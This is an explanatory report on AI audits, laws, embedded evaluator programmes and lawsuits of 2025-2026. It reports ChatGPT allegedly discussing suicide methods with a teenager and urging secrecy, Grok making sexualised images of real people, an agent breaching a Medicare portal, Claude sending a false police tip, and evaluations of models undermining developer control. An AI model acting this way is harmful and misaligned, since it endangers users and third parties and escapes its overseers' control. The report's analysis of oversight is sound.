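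Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply, and the results must be made public (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, in the second of the law's two stages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers therefore have about 18 months from the signing of the law to find auditors, who have the same period to work out what to check.

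Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is fair, but the auditor verifies only compliance. A developer that fully follows a weak framework could get a clean report even if its model does worse than every rival on every public benchmark.

These laws also deal with disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that recommends dangerous doses to customers one at a time would almost certainly fall outside the definition, even if it harmed more than 50 of them over a year. The European code concentrates on similar dangers, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Product liability, consumer protection and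 medical law have to deal with other harms.

### Deployers and users

The AI Act regulates deployers mainly when they use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to supervise the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until December 2027.

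An online pharmacy's chatbot isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It might still count as a medical device if the pharmacy intends it to recommend treatment, and then stricter rules for devices would apply too. The Act also uses the term "provider" differently from most people in the industry. A pharmacy that builds a chatbot on another company's model and offers it under its own name is the provider of the chatbot, though not of the model, so it must make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine.

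A company becomes the provider of the model as well if it changes the model enough. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggests drawing the line where the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means:

3 × 10^25 / 3 = 10^25 operations

If a company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, it can use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Training a model further on a pharmacy's own records would take a tiny fraction of that, and writing instructions for a chatbot involves no training.

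This threshold is easy to apply, but it is based on computing power rather than danger. Someone can remove much of the safety training from an openly released model with very little computing, and would not become its provider under the guideline. Running the same safety benchmark before and after such a change would give the best evidence of its effect, but no rule requires this.

Ordinary users have almost no duties under the Act, because it does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. The developer's usage policy mostly determines what they may do. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids tailored medical advice without the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. Anthropic requires companies that give consumers medical guidance to have a qualified person review it and to disclose that AI was involved. A pharmacy whose chatbot recommends doses without a pharmacist's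 involvement may therefore be breaking its contract with the developer, even if the law allows the practice.

These rules are sensible, and a developer can enforce them faster than any court by cutting off access. But the developer earns money from the customers it would have to cut off, and outsiders seldom see whether it looks for violations. The policies also let the developer point to the rule a pharmacy broke after an accident, even if the developer had known for months that pharmacies were ignoring that rule.

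### Protection for people who test models

Usage policies typically forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is what a red-teamer does. A researcher who tests jailbreaks without permission can lose the account needed for the work, and may worry about a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts.

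American law only partly protects researchers who test AI systems. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer-crime statute for good-faith security research. But the department can change this policy, and the policy does not stop a company from suing. It also may not cover research on matters like bias or bad medical advice, which are not security flaws in the usual sense. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting this kind of AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It thought the researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

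The state laws protect employees rather than outsiders. In Illinois, for example, staff who raise safety concerns get confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Europe's Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to a model with systemic risk after its release. The signatory also agrees not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse customers' data, create a serious danger to the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. Unless disclosure would make the danger much worse, a signatory can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days, which gives it time to block a jailbreak but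 doesn't let it suppress the finding.

A signatory sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, which is a weakness because a critic it turns away gets neither the access nor the protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments and developers create safe harbours for good-faith testers who follow established practices. This condition is meant to stop criminals from escaping punishment by describing an attack as research.

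### Washington: an order and a bill

In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It calls for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and sets no test that a model must pass.

It is debatable how voluntary this is in practice. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and an October analysis in *Lawfare* described the outcome as a de facto licensing system. In early November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. An agency that sees a model before release is in a strong position to hold its developer accountable, but outsiders cannot judge whether the agency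 treats companies alike if they don't know what it looks for.

Companies are trying to influence what comes next. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law the day after the order (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In the same week, Republican Congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic Congresswoman Lori Trahan released a long draft called the Great American AI Act.

On 23 July they introduced the part of the draft on the most advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the same day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version. The full text is still to come, so its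 details may change.

As introduced, the bill sorts developers into tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The figures come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
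| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on developing AI | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending is a total for the previous three years.

The third tier matters most here. The auditor of a large developer checks whether it complied with its obligations, as in Illinois. The verifier of a very large developer could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether its safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard addresses safety itself, but two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether a developer meets it, because there is no agreed way to weigh a small chance of catastrophe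 against the benefits of a useful product. The summary mentions no benchmark that would settle such a disagreement.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, and a court could review the order. Violating it would cost up to $10 million per day. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. The bill would therefore give the government more formal power over dangerous models than it has today, but limit the kind of improvised pressure it used in June.

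Under the bill, states would lose the power to impose their own duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. The bill's sponsors have the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. States could still regulate deployers and protect children. The Institute for Law and AI called the longer draft the best federal attempt so far, but wanted it to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

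Critics also doubt that the bill would create an office able to do the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for an existing federal AI centre and let it pay technical experts above the usual government scale. The bill gives nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce but provides little beyond the title. This objection is serious because the official would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers, and would negotiate with companies that can pay the same experts several times as much.

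### Access by agreement

While Congress deliberates, developers have begun to let some evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. By then a company may have used the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could do its worst damage in that period. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and testing the model alone will not reveal gaps in them. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself, but the argument is sound and applies even to good benchmarks.

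In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In October Anthropic gave such access to six people from METR and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' position, because Anthropic entered the agreement by choice and can end it, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

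OpenAI's programme, which the company described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, began in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group has its own subject and terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine OpenAI's control over them. They will examine whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind them.

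Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a smaller task. For six weeks from early December, its staff will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on any request for more access, and pays for computing but not for the work. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

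Other researchers have made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

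Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. The restriction on talking to employees seems the most damaging limit, because evaluators who don't know where to look depend on employees to tell them. Employees are much less likely to do so if they must first appear on a list or if their employer will join the conversation.

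### Who can stop a report

An evaluator who learns something alarming also needs to be able to publish it. The agreements have similar names but different terms on publication.

| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | Can it remove or delay anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run through ordinary paid access | No, but it can close the account | No |
| Evaluators under the EU code, after release | No | Can normally delay for up to 30 business days |
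| METR staff at Anthropic | No | Can require narrow redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Only for results about internal-only models | Can request redactions and a delay |
| METR's report on several companies, early 2026 | Could withdraw from the project without public notice | Could redact or anonymise its own non-public information |

Evaluators with more access are less free to publish, and those with the most access have to negotiate over what they print. This complicates accountability, but some restriction is unavoidable because publishing a working attack or a trade secret also does harm.

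A company's right to withdraw without public disclosure is harder to defend. METR describes the terms in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and concedes that they were not designed to provide robust accountability. A company with bad results had the most reason to withdraw, and if it had, readers could not have known that it ever took part. METR still counts the terms as progress, because some earlier agreements let companies approve its reports before publication.

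The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also leaves a large gap. The public will learn from Transluce how OpenAI tests the models it has released, but nothing about any model it considers too dangerous to release. The complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has real power to act on them. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for delays to models and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a campaign that is otherwise critical of the company's oversight. But the committee belongs to the same organisation, and outsiders don't know when or why it asked for those delays.

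Transluce and Apollo Research have both secured the right to describe the limits of their own evaluations. Every access agreement should include this right, because it burdens the developer very little and lets readers tell whether an evaluator found no problem or was unable to look for one.

People have also discussed an industry standards body since Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay in July 2026. Such a body could end negotiations over terms by writing one set for everyone. American stockbrokers have a similar body, FINRA, which the industry funds and which can examine, fine and expel its members. But brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, and a government agency has to approve most of its rules. Without those two features, an AI standards body would be a voluntary association that a developer could leave after a bad result.

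### Four levels of assurance

An "independent audit" could be anything from a two-week test to a year spent inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI and a large group of researchers, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these audits. The levels grade how confident a reader can be in the auditor's conclusions, not how safe the company is.

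At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all advanced AI. At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole, including how it makes decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues want the companies with the most advanced models to reach this level soon.

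The third and fourth levels are not yet possible. Each requires the auditor to verify more of the company's statements, until at the fourth the auditor can rule out any significant deception. To do that, an auditor would have to know, for example, that the tested model is the one the company uses and that no other copy is running elsewhere.

A pilot with Google shows that outsiders are still far from being able to verify a test without taking the company's word for it. The test ran on hardware that produces a signed record of which code it ran. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that running the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on open software alone proved too much work, so AVERI had to accept some code that it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the record, so the company was still vouching for itself. The extra computing cost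 less than 5%. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and people reviewing code, which better hardware won't remove.

METR's access at Anthropic seems close to the second level, and Transluce's pilot closer to the first. The groups have been careful about such labels. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It would help if companies that cite METR's work were equally careful.

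The Illinois law also has a gap, because it requires an audit but leaves buyers to find out how thorough it was. Audits at the first and second levels could both satisfy a demand for independence but justify very different amounts of trust.

### Whether audits become a formality

Many people expect audits to become paperwork that protects the company, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that they could become a "checkbox exercise". New York City already has some experience of this with automated hiring tools. Since July 2023, employers there who use them have had to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports.

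The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because the rule covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. That discretion was the law's main defect. SB 315 largely avoids it by using computing power and revenue to determine who needs an audit, and so few companies qualify that an official could easily contact them all. A different kind of discretion remains, because the auditor has to work from the vague safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues criticised. The FRONTIER Act would help by setting minimum requirements for frameworks, provided that competent people write those requirements.

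The other worry is capture, since the developer in Illinois chooses and pays its auditor. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

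This evidence supports both sides of the argument. Audits that companies buy for themselves can be nearly worthless, but changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor can make them useful. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. AI audits would also be harder to check than pollution audits, where a second inspector can measure the same chimney's emissions. Two auditors who read the same safety framework may honestly disagree about whether the company followed it.

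Repeat checks are the part that AI oversight could copy most easily. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It also wants auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Several of its contributors work for organisations that test AI models or hope to audit their makers, and would gain from a law that required more auditing. They would also be bound by these rules, which makes the proposal more believable than a simple request for business. Under a milder check in the FRONTIER Act, a congressional watchdog would report every year on whether the verifiers had remained independent of the industry.

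Even an honest audit is soon out of date, because an Illinois auditor will visit once a year, while the leading developers release new models every few months and change their safeguards in between. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion should come with a list of the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. If a pharmacy relied on a March audit and the developer replaced the model in April, the pharmacy would then learn that month that the audit was no longer valid.

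## Lawsuits and incidents: who was held responsible?

The new laws on advanced AI mostly concern disasters that have not happened yet. When someone claims an AI system has caused harm, courts and regulators usually have to rely on older rules about defective products, negligence and false advertising. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 show how hard it is to apply these rules to AI. Most of what outsiders know about these cases comes from accusations and company statements, because courts and regulators have published few findings.

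### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that he told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts for months. They say it discussed methods with him, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a farewell note.

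The family's main claim is that ChatGPT is a defective product. Under California's strict product liability, they must show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. They don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but they do for their negligence claim. They say a reasonable company would have tested the model thoroughly before launch and made it stop conversations about suicide. They add that OpenAI failed to warn parents of the danger.

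Much of the family's evidence comes from OpenAI's written rules. In 2022 OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, it told ChatGPT instead to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it moved suicide from the list of forbidden content to a list of subjects that need extra care. The family says OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. But in the new rules OpenAI also told ChatGPT not to encourage self-harm and to suggest sources of help, and it may instead have wanted to avoid turning away someone in distress.

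In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death by suicide. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It added that he had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had said people ignored his cries for help. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes another part of the filing, which lists "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as possible causes. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

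Misuse is a narrow defence in California. It clears a manufacturer completely only if the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had written instructions for conversations about suicide, so it can hardly argue that such a conversation was unforeseeable. A user's fault can still reduce the damages, but jurors would have to assign part of the blame to a teenager in crisis. OpenAI's terms also require minors to have a parent's permission, but that rule helps the company less if, as the family says, it did not meaningfully check users' ages.

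The argument about causation is stronger than the one about the 100 referrals. A person can have been at risk for years, and it is hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. But ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given dangerous answers in between. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the family quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders could not check either side's account against the full record.

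A judge in San Francisco grouped 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT at the end of January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the families and OpenAI were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, strict product liability does not apply, and the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

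Judges elsewhere have made only preliminary rulings. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In an earlier suit over a teenager who had used Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, the judge let most claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech defence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

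### Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over eight days. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Not all of these images were illegal, but some reports concerned sexualised pictures of children.

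X said that it removes illegal content and suspends accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Probed by UK Over Grok's Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Its owner, Elon Musk, said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Holding users responsible is fair to the victims, since the users asked for the images, but it doesn't account for xAI's role. Unlike someone uploading a picture they already had, these users had xAI's model make the images, and Grok's account posted them.

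X belonged to xAI, so the same group of companies had developed the model, deployed it and published the results. The group could not blame a supplier or a customer further down the chain, so it could only blame the users.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 into whether X had broken its duties under the Online Safety Act (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Britain's data protection office, the European Union and California's justice department also began investigations, according to the law firm Macfarlanes.

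X responded within days, saying it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. According to another law firm, Crowell & Moring, the restriction covers all users but only in places where such images are illegal. Ofcom welcomed the change on 15 January but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

This was a much faster fix than the lawsuits against OpenAI have produced, but X also faced public anger and talk of a ban, so the fix can't be credited to Ofcom alone. At that point, Ofcom had not found that X had broken the law. When somebody later made a freedom of information request about X's response to its enquiries, Ofcom refused, citing a legal exemption. A company can therefore explain itself fully to a regulator without the public learning what it said.

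### Harm that no user intended

OpenAI and Anthropic could not blame malicious users for two incidents in the summer of 2026. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government only learned of it in September. *Information Age* reported in November that the prime minister had called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government had begun planning stricter rules.

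During testing by Anthropic in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with other unintended actions by Claude on real websites, and described the overall impact as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*.

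Each developer was plainly responsible for its own agent in the everyday sense, but it is harder to say which law it broke. Under Australia's main law against unauthorised access to data, prosecutors must show that a person meant to gain access and knew it was not allowed. Pennsylvania's law on false police reports also depends on what somebody knew, but a company can be careless without anyone there knowing what its agent is doing. A victim could sue for negligence, but could recover little if the incident did little damage.

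The delays are easier to judge, because people were responsible for monitoring the agents and reporting what they did. Australia's rules on reporting data breaches apply mainly to the organisation that holds the data, so they are poorly suited to cases where a developer discovers that its own agent has entered somebody else's system. The American reporting laws mostly concern more serious incidents. A single figure of "two months" also doesn't show whether a company was slow to notice, which calls for better monitoring, or slow to tell anyone, which calls for a legal deadline.

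The false tip also shows that testers can cause harm themselves. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Outside evaluators should take the same care, since a false tip causes the police the same trouble whoever runs the test.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The American military uses Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, to help choose targets. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *Newsweek* wrote in November that press reports based on accounts from American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

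*Outlook India* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in it, according to *The Next Web*.

These statements could all be true. Suppose a database still listed the school as a military building. The software could have displayed the entry correctly, the model could have summarised it accurately, and an officer could have approved the strike in good faith. But somebody would still have been responsible for keeping the database up to date, and somebody else for deciding how much checking each target needed.

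The claim that a human made the final decision also depends on how much time that person had. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so each may have had much longer, but the military has not published the figures. Without them, the officer who approved the strike could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. It holds most of the records and is one of the parties under suspicion. The children's families would find it very hard to sue in the United States, because the government is immune from lawsuits over combat operations and courts have extended some of that protection to military contractors.

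### What existing tests covered

The benchmarks described earlier covered some of the same subjects as these cases, but not the failures themselves.

| Failure | Closest existing test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's alleged answers to a suicidal teenager | AILuminate, which covers suicide and self-harm | Conversations longer than one exchange |
| Grok's edited photographs | AILuminate, which covers sexual crimes | Images |
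| The breach of the Medicare portal | PropensityBench, a test of dangerous actions | The developer's controls on a live system |
| The false tip to the police | PropensityBench | Accidents caused by the test itself |
| The strike on the school | None of those described | Military data and procedures |

A chatbot with a perfect AILuminate score could still have been involved in all five events. AILuminate has a much narrower purpose, so this is not really a criticism of it, but a buyer or a judge should be wary of a developer who cites such a grade as evidence that the product was safe in some other use.

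Anyone could see the pictures Grok produced, so a benchmark was hardly needed to show the failure. A test would have been more useful before release, when a few dozen requests might have revealed the problem, and again after the repair, to check whether it worked. Because the restriction depends on local law, the tester would have to repeat the requests from several countries.

### The FTC and the state lawsuits

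The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can investigate a company without waiting for a victim to sue. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, *Axios* reported. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

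A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean that the FTC has found anything wrong. But it lets the FTC ask what a company knew about an incident and when, and the company cannot simply decline to answer, as it could if a benchmark maker asked.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight new complaints share long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also cite OpenAI's own admissions about agents that got out of control, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests them.

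Test results are useful in cases about a company's claims, because a court or agency can compare what the company said with what a tester found. The FTC has done this on a small scale. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it was 53% accurate on general text. In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, of claiming without evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias, citing NIST's test results. Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on the test results.

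A company can avoid most accusations of deception by saying little about safety. The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices, where a product causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In an unfairness case, the agency would have to prove the harm as well as the test result.

### Scores as evidence in court

The Raine family's complaint relies on several test results. The first two come from a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. On questions about instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when each test was a conversation with several exchanges. The family argues that OpenAI created an illusion of safety by testing the model in a way that doesn't match how people use it.

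The comparison is damaging but imperfect, because the two tests used different prompts and the second may also have been harder in other ways. OpenAI also published the lower figure four months after Adam died, so it is evidence of how the model behaved but does not prove what the company knew in April. The family also cites a blog post from the day they sued, in which OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This suggests that OpenAI knew before it published the post, but the post does not say when it learned.

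The date matters more for some legal claims than for others. TIME reported that the family's lawyers would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That is roughly what they must prove to get punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. For a strict liability claim of defective design, they need to prove only that the product was too dangerous. For a failure-to-warn claim, it is enough that the company could have known of the risks, so a developer cannot protect itself by refusing to run tests.

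Another figure concerns what OpenAI could have done. The family says that the company's software detects messages about self-harm with up to 99.8% accuracy and flagged 377 of Adam's messages, but that nothing stopped the conversations. Suppose the software wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless messages. Ending a conversation after a single flag would then interrupt two million harmless messages in every billion. But a user would have to send a great many harmless messages to collect 377 false flags:

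377 / 0.002 = 188,500 messages

OpenAI could therefore have set a limit on the number of flags per account and caught very few people by mistake. If the family's figures are right, this seems to help them more than the 73.5% does, because it points to a specific precaution the company could have taken.

A developer can cite a good benchmark score as evidence that it took reasonable care. But a court can decide that an industry's usual practice is not careful enough. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though many other owners did not supply them either. A car that meets every federal safety standard can still be legally defective, so meeting a voluntary benchmark would not fully protect an AI developer either.

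A good score would be stronger evidence of care if the test resembled the use that led to the harm. For the pharmacy whose chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, a test of the finished chatbot on questions about doses would be good evidence, far better than the developer's grade for general safety. But if the pharmacy's test found a problem and it launched the chatbot anyway, the result could count against it.

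The score must also be admissible as evidence. In American federal courts, judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for jurors to hear, and they may ask whether others have checked the method and how often it goes wrong. A benchmark that keeps its prompts and graders secret will face objections because the other side cannot examine it. MLCommons's draft jailbreak test would face even stronger objections because its grader makes so many mistakes. A saved conversation that shows the failure is much easier to defend.

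None of the five cases has led to a published court ruling that relied on a benchmark score. A British case from 2020 comes fairly close. The Court of Appeal ruled against the police in South Wales partly because they had never properly checked whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. The decision depended on a duty that applies only to public bodies, but it shows that a court can hold a deployer responsible for failing to test software, even without evidence that the software was biased.

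### Whom the public blames

If these lawsuits reach juries, ordinary people will divide the blame. Experiments suggest how they might do so, although the participants usually read a short invented story and face no consequences for their answers.

People are willing to blame a machine, as Nguyen and colleagues found with their mock jurors. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same decision, but gave the human more responsibility for putting things right in future. In another 2021 paper, Lima and colleagues surveyed more than 3,500 people about punishing AI. Many wanted to punish automated systems, though they did not believe the punishment would deter anything.

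Blaming the AI itself could help developers, because jurors would then assign less blame to companies. Judges can prevent this by telling jurors that an AI cannot be at fault, but the mock jurors' answers suggest that some of the blame would then shift to the victim or the user.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame in hypothetical cases where a car controlled jointly by a human and an automated driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the machine less than the human. The same tendency could work against the officer in the Minab case and the pharmacist who checks a chatbot's advice.

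Giving jurors an error rate can change their verdict. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) showed 1,334 American adults an invented lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. When the missed finding was a brain bleed that an AI had spotted, 73% of participants sided with the patient. That share fell to 49% when they also learned how often the AI's warnings were false. In a second version, about lung cancer, it fell only from 79% to 73%, which could be due to chance. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to contest which scores the jury sees and who explains them.

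### Why disputed cases are not typical

Lawsuits are not enough to work out how often AI systems cause harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people, compared with 33 lawsuits in San Francisco. Neither number measures how many of those people ChatGPT harmed or helped.

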